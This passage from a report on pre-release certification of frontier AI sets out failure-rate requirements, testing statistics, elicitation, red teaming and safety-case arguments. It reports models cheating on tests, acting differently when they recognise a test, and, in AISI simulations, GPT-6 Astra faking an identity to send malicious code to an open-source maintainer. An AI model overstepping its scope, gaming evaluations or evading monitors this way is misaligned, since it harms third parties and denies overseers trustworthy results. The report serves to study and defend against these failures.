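A certifier could ask a developer to argue in the same way about the scope condition. The developer would list the further safeguards it had considered, such as having a person approve every connection outside the operator's network, and estimate what each would cost and how many failures it would prevent. If a cheap safeguard would halve the number of failures, the certifier could refuse the certificate until the developer added it, and a court could review the comparison. The standard would also become stricter as safeguards got cheaper,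 without anyone having to rewrite it.

A standard that requires every practicable precaution would work less well for AI than for nuclear plants, at least at first. Both sides of the comparison depend on estimates of risk, and a certifier would have no earlier decisions to draw on. The standard also needs an upper limit on risk, because a developer might take every practicable precaution and still have a model that is too dangerous to release.

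### Drafting S1 and S2

The certifier has to define the scope before it can set that upper limit for the scope condition. It could require the operator to list, before a task begins, the files, accounts and networks that the model may use, and treat everything else as forbidden. Testers could then find most breaches by comparing the model's actions with the list, but they would also count some harmless acts as breaches, such as opening a public manual that the operator forgot to include.

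"Stays within" seems to mean that the model never leaves its scope, but no finite number of tests can show that something never happens. The certifier therefore needs to set a maximum failure rate. Counting failures per task makes sense, where a task runs from the operator's instruction to the model's final report. If the certifier counted them per action, a developer could lower the rate by having its model take more harmless steps.

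The harm also varies. A model that edits the wrong file in its operator's own repository causes a nuisance that the operator can usually undo. A model that breaks into another company's server harms people who never agreed to use it. A single rate would be too strict for the first or too lax for the second, so the certifier writes two requirements:

- **S1:** the model takes unauthorised actions in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks, at 95% confidence.
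- **S2:** the model takes unauthorised actions that reach a third party's system in fewer than 1 in 100,000 tasks.

The confidence level in S1 limits the role of luck by requiring that a model with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse have at most a 5% chance of passing. Under S1, the developer that found four failures in 10,000 tasks would know that it had narrowly passed, and that a fifth failure would have meant running more tasks or improving the model. The certifier could refuse a model with five failures without seeming arbitrary, and a court could check the calculation.

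S2 has no confidence level because establishing such a low rate through testing alone would require hundreds of thousands of tasks, compared with a few thousand for S1. The developer will probably need other evidence as well.

The certifier could derive the figure in S2 from a risk threshold. Suppose operators give the model 100 million tasks a year, and one in every 1,000 intrusions into outside systems does serious damage. A model at the limit of S2 would intrude in 1,000 tasks a year and do serious damage in one of them. If the legislature had decided to accept no more than one such incident a year, the limit would be about right. But if use grew tenfold and the failure rate stayed the same, the model would cause ten serious incidents a year. The certifier would have to cap use or tighten S2 as use grew.

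S1 and S2 specify how often failures may happen without listing the ways a model might leave its scope. This avoids part of the conflict between Salvador's second and third tests.

### What the rewriting loses

S1 is an average, so it can hide failures concentrated in one kind of task. Suppose the model meets an obstacle in 1% of tasks and breaks its permissions to get round it in 9% of those, but never breaks them otherwise. Its overall failure rate is 0.9 in 1,000, which is below the limit, but an operator would want to know that it fails so often when it meets an obstacle. The certifier could set a separate limit for those tasks.

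S1 also treats all unauthorised actions alike, so reading one forbidden file counts the same as deleting a year of records. It also relies on the operator's list, so a model might persuade a junior employee to add a database to the list and then use the database without breaking S1, even though the operator never meant to allow it. Most people would say this model had left its authorised scope.

Counting failures by task works poorly when several copies of a model work together, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. One copy might find a password while doing its own task properly and pass it to another copy, which uses it to break in. The testers would record one failure, although the copies' combined behavior was worse than either copy's alone.

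The rates hold only for tasks like the ones in the test. Operators tend to give better models longer tasks, which offer more chances to overstep, and researchers have found that models can behave differently when tested. The certifier should therefore keep the original scope condition alongside S1 and S2, so that it can refuse a model that meets both requirements but has plainly failed to stay within its scope.

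### How errors add up across many tests

The scope condition alone produces at least two tests, and a full certification basis might need dozens. Each test will sometimes give the wrong result. If a basis has 40 tests that each pass a compliant model 98% of the time, and their errors are independent, a compliant model has about a 45% chance (0.98^40) of passing all of them, so the certifier would reject more than half of compliant models.

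A certification scheme could let developers repeat a failed test once with new tasks. A compliant model would then fail a requirement only if it failed both tests by chance, which would happen 0.04% of the time.

| Number of tests | Chance that a compliant model passes all, with one attempt each | Chance with one retest allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 99.6% |
| 20 | 67% | 99.2% |
| 40 | 45% | 98.4% |
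| 100 | 13% | 96.1% |

Retests also help models that should fail. If a test wrongly passes a non-compliant model 10% of the time, allowing one retest raises that to 19%. With unlimited retests, almost any model would pass eventually. Making each test larger is better because it reduces both kinds of error, though it costs more. A compliant model would need about a 99.87% chance of passing each test to have a 95% chance of passing all 40 at the first attempt.

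In practice the errors won't be fully independent. The same fault in the testing software might make a model fail several tests at once, and the chance of passing all 40 would then be higher than 45%. But a longer list still tends to produce more false failures, so a certifier that adds requirements to make its basis comprehensive also has to make its tests more accurate.

### Whether any list of threats can be enough

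Even with perfect tests, a model could meet every requirement in the basis and then cause a disaster that nobody had thought to write a requirement for. Salvador considers this perhaps the most serious challenge to approving AI before release. The usual way to write a basis is to list the ways a system could cause harm and set a requirement for each. Airliners, for example, must have an emergency way for a flight attendant to enter the cockpit because somebody imagined that the pilots could become incapacitated.

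*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) explains why this is harder with AI than with drugs. Drug regulators know where to look for most of the danger. For instance, many drugs strain the liver, and researchers have long measured how often that causes damage and what happens to patients afterwards. With frontier AI, it may be impossible to assign a probability even to harms people can name, and there may be others nobody has imagined.

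People also tend to assume that the worst thing that has happened is the worst that can happen. Carpenter and Ezell call this the Lucretius problem, a term from the writer Nassim Taleb. A certifier that wrote its basis after the incidents of 2026 would probably include careful requirements about agents escaping from test environments, but might include none about a danger that had not yet caused an incident.

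Asking experts to attack the model doesn't fully solve this, because they mostly try scenarios they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this approach to the stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

Threats can also interact, so even a complete list of separate threats might not be enough. After the attacks of September 2001, airlines fitted reinforced cockpit doors to keep hijackers out. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out and flew the aircraft into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. The door had an emergency entry system, but someone inside could override it so that hijackers couldn't use it. The designers had planned for hijackers and for unconscious pilots, but the protection against hijackers also let a pilot who wanted to crash keep the rest of the crew out.

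One reply is that aircraft and drug regulators have always had incomplete lists and have improved them after accidents. This is a good reply for most failures under S1, which are small enough to learn from, but a poor one for an engineered pandemic, since the first accident could kill millions of people.

Carpenter and Ezell say they have not shown that approval regulation of AI is impossible. Better tests and changes in the industry could make it more suitable. They also warn against imposing the strictest possible rules just because somebody can imagine a terrible outcome. The list is still incomplete, but their warning is sensible, since a certifier that refused every model because of unknown dangers would never approve anything.

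A stronger reply is that requirements don't have to specify threats. S2 limits intrusions into other people's systems whatever method the model uses, including methods nobody has thought of. The certifier can set similar limits on other outcomes that testers can observe. This works less well for harms outside the monitored systems, such as a user following the model's instructions in a private laboratory.

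The certifier can also keep a general requirement to cover whatever the specific ones miss. Under US aviation rules, even if an aircraft meets all the detailed standards, the FAA must also find that no feature makes it unsafe for its category before issuing a type certificate. An AI certifier with a similar power could refuse to certify a model because of a danger it found during the review. This would bring back some of the uncertainty that S1 and S2 removed, so the certifier should have to identify the danger in writing and show its evidence.

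Salvador wants agreement on a certification basis to mean that the regulator considers a model ready for release if it meets every requirement. No certifier could honestly claim that for a frontier model yet. A certifier could certify that the model met the listed requirements and that a serious search had found no other danger that should stop the release. This certificate would still keep out models that fail requirements people already know how to write, but it would give less assurance than an airliner's certificate.

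## Planning and producing the compliance data

S1 and S2 limit how often a model may fail, but they don't specify which tasks the developer should run, with what tools, or what counts as a failure in a doubtful case. The developer settles these points in the certification plan, which matches every requirement to one or more tests and gives each test a pass mark, conditions and dates. The certifier approves the plan before testing begins. *Certified Safe* borrows the FAA's standard for approval, which is that the certifier should be able to see that the results would show compliance with the whole basis if every test succeeded.

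An entry for S1 might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Part of the entry | What the developer commits to |
|---|---|
| Test | 6,300 tasks, picked at random from the kinds of work it expects operators to assign |
| Pass mark | Unauthorised actions in at most two tasks |
| Model and tools | The release version with its release safeguards, and the tools customers will have |
| Limit per task | 100 million tokens (a token is a short piece of text) |
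| Instructions | Each task lists what the model may use and forbids everything else |
| Scoring | Software compares every action with the list; an attempt counts as a failure even if a safeguard blocks it |
| Dates | Check of the test environment on 1 March, testing from 8 to 19 March, data to the certifier by 26 March |

The developer and the certifier have to agree on all this before they see results, because a developer that knows its results can nearly always find a plausible reason to adjust them in its favor. If the model failed four tasks, the developer might argue that one was badly worded and that the forbidden file in another was harmless. Both points could be right, but the developer wouldn't have searched as hard for faults in the tasks the model passed. Agreeing in advance also protects the developer, because a certifier that dislikes the results can't raise the pass mark afterward.

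A plan can still change, and *Certified Safe* expects early results to prompt new tests. The developer and certifier can keep the benefit of agreeing in advance if they settle each change before running the test it affects.

Standard guidance would save them from negotiating every entry from scratch. The FAA's advisory circulars provide such guidance for aircraft, even for the floor markings that lead passengers to an exit, and Salvador proposes that an AI regulator issue its own. Guidance for S1 could define a task, set a minimum token limit, and specify how to score a blocked attempt. The certifier could then compare two developers' results, and a new developer wouldn't need prior experience with the process. The test tasks would still have to stay secret.

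Some of the material for such guidance exists. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published a protocol for elicitation experiments and principles for testing safeguards. An international network of government testing bodies also met in Seoul in 2026 to work on best practice. No certifier has yet turned this work into accepted methods for deciding whether to release a model.

### How many tasks S1 and S2 need

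The 6,300 tasks in the example come from a short calculation. Suppose the model fails any given task with probability p. It gets through one task without failing with probability 1-p, and through n tasks with probability (1-p)^n. The certifier wants a model that is exactly at the limit to have no more than a 5% chance of a clean record, so it sets

(1-p)^n = 0.05, which gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1-p).

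When p is small, this is close to 3/p. For S1, p is 1 in 1,000 and the developer needs 2,995 tasks without a failure. For S2, p is 1 in 100,000 and the developer needs 299,572 for the same confidence.

A plan that allows no failures needs the fewest tasks, but it rejects many good models. A model that fails one task in 10,000 fails a tenth as often as S1 allows, yet it has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 tasks. The developer can reduce that risk by running more tasks and allowing some failures. To find how many tasks to run, it adds up the probabilities of each number of failures the plan allows (zero, one and two, for example) and again sets the total to 5%.

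| Failures allowed | Tasks for S1 | Tasks for S2 | Chance that a model ten times better than the limit passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 300,000 | 74% |
| 1 | 4,750 | 475,000 | 92% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 630,000 | 97% |
| 5 | 10,500 | 1,050,000 | 99.9% |

If the basis contains 40 tests, only the last row reaches the 99.87% that each of them would need.

The developer also has to choose its row of the table in advance. Suppose it runs 3,000 tasks, sees one failure, extends the test to 4,750, sees another, extends it to 6,300 and sees no more. It has met the table's pass mark, but it has given itself three chances, so a model exactly at the limit would pass about 9% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Flexible stopping rules can still save a lot of money, and AISI has released a tool that stops a test once the estimate is precise enough. The plan has to include the stopping rule and a pass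 mark that allows for it.

The formula assumes that the tasks are independent, meaning that one result doesn't help predict another. Developers often make tasks by varying a template. If 3,000 tasks were 30 versions each of 100 templates, and the model behaved the same way on every version of a template, the developer would have only 100 independent observations. Zero failures would then rule out only failure rates above about 3%.

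It also assumes that the test tasks are representative of real ones. For example, the model from the drafting of S1 breaks its permissions in 9% of tasks with an obstacle and never otherwise, so it meets S1 if 1% of tasks have obstacles. If operators gave it harder work and 5% of tasks had obstacles, it would break its permissions in 4.5 of every 1,000 tasks. Testing it on more of the easier tasks, however many, would not have revealed this.

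Finally, the number of test tasks needed depends on what share of failures the scoring software detects. If it detects only half, 3,000 tasks with no detected failures support a limit of 2 failures per 1,000 tasks, and the developer needs 6,000 such tasks to show S1.

S2 is much harder to test. On one of AISI's hacking tests, a typical run by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At that price, 3,000 tasks would cost about $500,000, while the 300,000 tasks for S2 would cost about $50 million and take more than 500 years if run one after another. Most tasks are shorter, and a developer can run thousands at once, but it would still have to write 300,000 tasks that are really different from one another.

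In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini explained that someone who starts with no idea how reliable a system is, and sees it run for some period without a failure, can expect only about an even chance of another such period. They concluded that testing alone cannot establish the very low failure rates that some safety-critical software needs. The most expensive test in the plan uses 300,000 tasks. At the invented rate of 100 million tasks a year used to derive S2, operators would give the model that many in little more than a day, and passing the test would give only roughly even odds that the model would complete them without a failure. For S2, the developer will have to add reasoning about what limits the model's access to outside systems.

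### Ability, elicitation and cheating

A capability test measures what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a company network. If the test is sound, a high score is strong evidence that the model has the ability. A low score is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it, because the tester may have given the model poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time, or the model may have held back. Testers try to rule out these explanations through elicitation, which means bringing out the model's full ability. They improve the prompts, add software that lets the model plan and use tools, train it further on similar tasks, switch off safeguards that would make it refuse, and let it work for longer.

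The amount of computing allowed can by itself decide a test's result. AISI's hacking test used Zero Energy, a simulated company network with good defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in, but Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The median run used 73.1 million tokens, so AISI would have recorded about half the runs as failures if it had stopped each one just short of that figure.

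AISI switched off the safeguards but still described the results as the minimum the models could do. More computing power, better supporting software or a human guide might have improved the results. A certifier could therefore use the test to show that a model had crossed a capability threshold, but could not use an older model's failures on the same network to show that it was safely below the threshold.

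*Certified Safe* would match elicitation to the planned release, so if customers will be able to train the model further, testers should train it further too. This is a sensible minimum, but people keep finding better ways to use a model after release, so the pass mark needs a margin for methods nobody has tried yet. The plan should also specify how much time, computing and expertise goes into elicitation, because a developer has little reason to work hard at making its own model look dangerous.

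Mistakes in the set-up can also raise or lower a score. A wrongly configured router in Zero Energy let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines, which made the test easier than AISI intended. OpenAI corrected health test results in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) 19 days after the model's release, again because of a misconfiguration. Just as FAA inspectors check an aircraft before its test flight, a certifier should have someone check the test environment before the developer uses it.

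The check of the test environment should cover whether the model can get out, because without reliable isolation, a test of the scope condition can cause the harm the condition is meant to prevent. In 2026 AISI ran seven models through 122 attempts at two simulated networks and found that agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

Cheating makes ability even harder to measure. METR, an evaluation organisation, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model can complete half the time. Task length is measured by how long skilled people take. In June 2026, METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a time horizon of about 11 hours if runs in which it cheated counted as failures, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR had already warned that its tasks couldn't give reliable measurements above 16 hours, so the higher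 figure is best read as "too long to measure".

Suppose a certifier required stricter safeguards for any model with a time horizon above eight hours. It could reasonably apply them to Sol, since even the lowest estimate is above that. If the limit were 40 hours, the result would depend entirely on the scoring rule, and a developer that chose the rule after testing would choose the one that put the model below the limit. Neither rule is obviously right, because a model that finds the answer key hasn't shown whether it can do the task. A better plan would be to count cheating as failure at first, then close the loophole and run those tasks again.

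The cheating is itself data for the scope condition, because AISI defines cheating as an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action taken to reach the goal. AISI found that every model it tried on its cyber tests cheated at least some of the time, and that Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of cases, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). That rate is more than a hundred times the limit in S1, although hard hacking tests give a model far more reason to cheat than ordinary work does.

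### Red teaming and ordinary work

In red teaming, people or other models deliberately try to make a model or its safeguards fail. One success proves that the failure is possible. If they find nothing, the result is only as convincing as the effort they put in, and even a large effort can miss a failure. Thousands of hours of testing on Fable 5 had not found the bypass in the Amazon report.

AISI used a form of red teaming to test the scope condition on GPT-6 Astra before its release. For *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) had an AI model write 100 scenarios in which the model under test was partway through a difficult hacking exercise. Its instructions listed parts of a network as in scope, earlier attempts had failed, and the internet seemed to be available by accident. Other AI models simulated the computers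 and people it dealt with, so nothing real was at risk. The testers ran each scenario five times and switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such attacks.

The testers were looking for a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that the target depends on. In the worst runs, GPT-6 Astra chose an open-source project outside the exercise, created a false identity, and submitted disguised malicious code to the project's maintainer. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra delivered the code in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. Some runs ended while the model was still stuck on an earlier step, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

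Small details of the test changed the results a great deal. For the ten scenarios in which Astra had misbehaved most, Souly and colleagues added one sentence to the instructions: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." Unauthorised attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission at least once in 82% of runs. It always received an automatic reply telling it to proceed using its best judgement, which it treated as approval in 44% of runs. A human operator might have refused. A certification plan therefore has to specify the wording of the instructions and the simulated operator's replies.

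OpenAI's own test gave a very different impression. The company simulated tasks of the kind its staff give to Codex, its coding agent, and counted how often a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 flags in 54,218 tasks for Astra, against 73 for Sol. In one flagged case, Astra took a service's login details and used them to read Slack messages.

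If each flag were one failure under S1, Astra would have failed about 0.6 times in 1,000 tasks and passed comfortably, while Sol would have failed about 1.3 times and been refused. But OpenAI counted only the more serious flags, and a monitor misses some failures. For S2, 54,218 tasks would be too few even with no failures.

Astra's failure rate was more than 450 times higher in AISI's test than in OpenAI's, and a different model behaved better in each test. OpenAI sampled ordinary work, which is what S1 needs, while AISI designed its scenarios to provoke misbehaviour. The 29.2% rate therefore doesn't estimate how often Astra would attack anyone in normal use, but it does show that, without its classifiers, the model often left its scope when it was stuck and saw a way to continue outside it.

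A certifier could conclude from AISI's result that Astra needed a separate limit for tasks with obstacles and that the developer should repeat the simulations with the classifiers on, but not that the released product fails S1. A good reason to require both tests in the plan is that a developer free to choose between them would choose its own.

### Trials with human participants

Some readiness conditions concern what people can do with a model's help. A biology test can show that a model answers questions better than experts do, but not that a beginner could follow its advice in a laboratory. To find out, researchers have to give the model to some people and not to others.

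Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of this kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers off. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

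Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks. The difference was clearest in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, but even that could have been chance. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have made success either less likely or more likely.

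That interval is too wide for a certifier to grant or refuse a certificate, unless its limit is very loose. The pooled estimate would support compliance for models of mid-2025 if the condition was that a model must not triple a beginner's chance of success, but it couldn't show whether they met a limit of a 50% increase. The trial also doesn't cover the strongest models of 2026, or people who are good at using AI. Four in ten of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

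The trial was too small because its planners overestimated how many beginners would finish. They expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to do so, and 150 people would have been enough to detect that difference. With a success rate of 6.6% on the internet alone, a standard calculation suggests that a trial would need about 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling. Waiting for the results would delay a developer's release by months. Two new models came out during the eight-week trial, and participants got access to both, so its results don't describe any one model.

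The trial by Hong and colleagues is still a good example of how to handle a plan. They registered the trial before it began and the statistical analysis before they knew who was in which group. After the trial ended, they decided that the pass mark for producing virus was unrealistic for the materials supplied, and cut it to a fifth. They could do this fairly because they didn't yet know which group would benefit. A test of S1 has no second group, so a developer that lowered the pass mark after the test would know whom the change helped.

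### Safeguards, security and limited release

Tests of safeguards measure how well refusals, classifiers and monitors hold up against someone trying to defeat them. Requiring safeguards that nobody can get past would exclude every system AISI had tested by December 2025, since it had found a way round the safeguards of each one, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But the time AISI's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a fortyfold increase. A certifier could therefore set the pass mark as the number of hours for which a team with stated skills must fail to get past the safeguards.

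A success rate per attempt can be misleading because an attacker can try many times. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page, to take control of it. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 330 of them would have an even chance of succeeding at least once. The plan should therefore set a pass mark for a whole campaign of attacks.

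Security tests look for ways to steal the model, tamper with it or take over the systems around it. They are best at finding specific holes. In 2025 CAISI, the US testing body, found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and at first thought attackers couldn't use them. It then combined them with an attack that hijacked the AI, and this worked about half the time (OpenAI, *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*, 2025). Testing the software and the model separately could have missed the combined attack.

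Records from a limited release are the only data about real work. OpenAI, for instance, at first restricted Astra to some of its own staff and monitored all its tool use. If 20 selected customers gave a model a total of 50,000 tasks a month (another invented figure), the developer would have the 6,300 tasks for S1 in four days and the 300,000 for S2 in six months. However, early customers tend to be more careful than later ones, and any failure could harm someone. The developer would first need permission for the limited release, supported by test data.

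### When a model can tell that it is being tested

Models can sometimes tell a test from ordinary use, and may behave differently when they do. The test tasks are then no longer representative, and running more of them doesn't help. Suppose a model oversteps its permissions in 5 of every 1,000 tasks in ordinary use, but recognises 90% of test tasks as tests and never oversteps in those. Testers would see an average of 0.5 failures per 1,000 tasks. The model would have about a 39% chance of passing S1 with 6,300 tasks and would almost certainly pass with 100,000, so the larger test would make the certifier more confident in a wrong result.

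Test recognition can also make the measured failure rate too high. Souly and colleagues think that Astra may have committed some of its attacks because it suspected that the environment was simulated, although they still found the behaviour concerning. A certifier who knows that a model recognised many of its tests therefore can't simply adjust the failure rate upwards. OpenAI accepts in its system card that observing no failures doesn't establish that Astra is reliable in other settings, and lists test recognition among the reasons for caution.

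The plan can at least require the developer to report with each result how often the model showed signs of recognising that it was being tested. If it did so in most tasks, the certifier should give the result little weight and rely more on records of real use and on barriers that work regardless of how the model behaves.

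## Building the safety argument and the security argument

A developer that carried out the plan for S1 might have records of 6,300 tasks and two failures. (As before, the figures are invented.) The records show what the model did during two weeks in March, but the scope condition concerns what it will do for customers over the following months, in tasks nobody has written yet. The developer still has to give a reason to think those tasks will resemble the tested ones.

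*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model trained to work on a single task for long periods. During limited use inside the company, the model failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access. The original test results may well have been accurate, in which case the mistake was to treat them as a good guide to real work.

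### What a safety case contains

A safety case sets out the reasoning from results to real use, so that someone else can check it. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain formally introduced the method for its nuclear industry in 1965, and the car industry, healthcare and high-rise building later adopted it. The method suits a regulator that sets a goal and leaves each operator to explain how its plant meets that goal. An AI certifier is in a similar position, because it can write S2 but can't tell a developer how to build a model that meets it.

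*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four components of a safety case: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. Engineers often draw these as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), in which the shape of a box shows its role. A case for S2 would include boxes like these:

| Element | Shape | What goes in it | Example from the case for S2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | Unauthorised actions reach a third party's system in fewer than 1 in 100,000 tasks |
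| Strategy | Parallelogram | The reasoning that splits a goal into smaller goals | This can happen only if the model oversteps and a barrier fails, so limit both |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to evidence | Records of the S1 test |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | The setting in which the goal should hold | The release version, with the tools customers will have |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | Something the argument relies on without proving it | Customers' tasks resemble the test tasks |
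| Justification | Oval marked J | Why a strategy or limit is reasonable | How the certifier arrived at 1 in 100,000 |

Arrows connect each goal to the smaller goals that support it, and the smallest goals to evidence. A reviewer can check at each arrow whether the upper claim would follow if everything below it were true. Developers can easily leave out the strategy, which is the argument linking a claim to its support. Feakins and colleagues point to a published AI example that claimed a system posed no risk of a new kind of cyberattack and cited evidence, but gave no argument connecting the two. Readers had to work out for themselves why the evidence would rule out such an attack.

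Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues proposed a way to build such a case for AI in *Safety Cases* (2024). The developer first describes everything it wants to deploy, including the software and people around the model, and lists the outcomes it must prevent. It justifies its assumptions about the setting, for example that customers who can train the model further will follow the terms of service. It then divides the whole into small systems, such as one agent and the filter that watches it, and argues that none is likely to cause a listed outcome alone. Finally, it considers what several of these systems could do together. For the scope condition, this last step must cover cooperating agents, which S1 and S2 handle poorly.

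### Four kinds of argument

Clymer and colleagues compare four kinds of argument for a model's safety with reasons to believe that a robber won't steal a diamond. An inability argument is like saying that the robber is a baby, a control argument that the robber is in jail, and a trustworthiness argument that the robber is honest. A deference argument is like saying that the head of the security company vouches for the diamond's safety.

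In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model couldn't cause the harm even with plenty of computing power and nobody watching. A red team lists ways of causing the harm and designs "proxy tasks", which are safe to run but which any model capable of the harm should be able to do. The developer trains the model on human demonstrations of these tasks and shows that it still fails. The developer must also argue that this training would have brought out a hidden ability, that the model won't gain the ability after release, and that the red team was about as inventive as real attackers. If the model also fails much easier versions of the tasks, the developer has a margin of safety against better prompts and tools.

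An inability argument can be very strong evidence for a weak model, but it weakens as models become more capable. Clymer and colleagues expect that an AI able to do half of the economy's cognitive work would have some dangerous capabilities. Developers of the strongest models can no longer use an inability argument for S2, because GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's well-defended simulated network.

In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model could cause harm without safeguards and claims that the safeguards prevent it. Testers look for ways past the safeguards, assuming that the model or its user is trying as hard as possible to cause the harm. The developer also needs evidence that nobody can steal the weights and run the model elsewhere. If one of the safeguards is another AI model, the developer needs evidence that this second model is reliable.

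A control argument fails once the model can invent attacks that the testers can't. According to *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025), this becomes a difficulty when a model is comparable to human experts. Clymer and colleagues are more optimistic, because testers know how the safeguards work, can try again after each failure, and can use AI themselves. Their doubts begin when a model produces work that people can't reliably evaluate. In hacking, the strongest models of late 2026 are probably between these two levels of ability.

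In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the model could cause the harm but won't. The developer needs records of good behaviour in a wide range of situations and a reason to expect that behaviour to continue. Rare inputs or differences between testing and use can defeat the argument. A model that has learned to please its graders might behave well only while they can tell good work from bad, and another might drift from its instructions during long runs. The hardest case is a model that behaves well only until it sees a good chance to misbehave. These failures are harder to rule out in more capable models, and Clymer and colleagues think that a cautious trustworthiness argument for advanced models will probably require fundamental research. Yet according to *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, developers will have to rely on trustworthiness once inability and control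 arguments fail.

Deference means accepting an AI adviser's judgment that another model is safe. The developer has to show that the adviser judges at least as well as the people who would otherwise decide, and must use a trustworthiness argument to show that it is honest. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues thought AI was far from good enough for this role. A more capable adviser could notice more problems, but people would find it harder to tell when it was wrong.

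Clymer and colleagues rated 16 arguments on how soon a developer could use them, how strong they could be, and how well they would work for very powerful systems. No argument got the top rating on all three criteria, so developers will usually need to combine arguments.

### The argument for S2

The case for S2 combines a trustworthiness argument with a control argument. The S1 test shows how often the model tries to overstep, and a barrier stops most of those attempts from reaching anyone else. Suppose the barrier is a network filter that blocks every address the operator has not listed. The filter runs on separate equipment to which the model has no login. The argument then has four steps:

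1. The model attempts an unauthorised action in at most 1 in 1,000 tasks. The S1 test supports this, because it counts an attempt as a failure even if a safeguard blocks it.
2. When the model attempts to reach a third party's system, the filter fails to stop it at most 1 time in 100.
3. The model has no way to reach a third party's system except through the filter.
4. The model therefore reaches a third party's system without authorisation in at most 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000 of tasks.

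For the second step, the developer needs about 300 trials without a filter failure, by the same formula as for S1 (0.99^n = 0.05 gives n = 299). Adding the 6,300 tasks for S1 brings the total to about 6,600 runs, whereas testing S2 directly would take 300,000.

A model exactly at the S1 limit would attempt an unauthorised action about once in 1,000 ordinary tasks, so collecting 300 attempts from ordinary work would take about 300,000 tasks, as many as the direct test. To reduce this work, testers would give the model tasks designed to provoke attempts to break out. The developer then has to argue that the filter would work as well against attempts that arise in ordinary work.

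The third step may be the easiest to get wrong, although it looks obvious. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked an outside project by sending disguised code to its maintainer. A filter that checks only addresses would allow this attack if the operator lets its model use a code-sharing website. The developer would have to block the website or add a second barrier that examines what the model sends.

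### When one cause defeats both protections

The multiplication works only if the 1 in 100 describes the filter's failures in tasks where the model has already tried to leave its scope. In symbols:

P(third party reached) = P(attempt) × P(filter fails | attempt)

The vertical bar means "given that". A developer could easily measure something else, for example by running a script that tries to connect to 300 forbidden addresses. This would test the filter against simple connection requests, but a model that is stuck and trying other ways to finish its task may also try to get around the filter.

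Suppose the filter fails once in 5,000 scripted attempts but once in five when a model is looking for a way past it. The scripted test would have about a 94% chance of recording no failures. If nine in ten real attempts came from such a model, the filter would fail in about 18% of all real attempts. A model exactly at the S1 limit would then reach third parties in 18 of every 100,000 tasks, which is 18 times the limit in S2, even though the developer would have calculated that the requirement was met.

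Engineers have a similar problem with cars. If a brake cable occasionally snaps, they can fit separate brakes to each wheel, so that the driver can still stop unless all of them fail together. Clymer and colleagues use this example to explain why a safety case should concentrate on failures that happen together. For S2, several things could defeat both protections at once:

- The operator lists an outside server by mistake. The scoring software and the filter use the same list, so neither treats a visit to the server as unauthorised.
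- A web page contains instructions that persuade the model to leave its scope and explain how to get past the filter.
- The developer uses a second AI model to watch the first and trains both on similar data, so they make the same mistakes.
- Somebody has planted a trigger phrase during training that makes both models misbehave.
- The model has waited for a moment when the barrier is down.

The developer has to measure the barrier in cases where the model is trying to get out. AISI's simulations would be a good starting point. Astra delivered malicious code in 29.2% of runs with its classifiers off. If that rate held, a developer would need about 1,030 runs to see 300 attacks and could then count how many the barrier stopped. The developer would also have to write many more scenarios than AISI's 100 to keep the runs independent.

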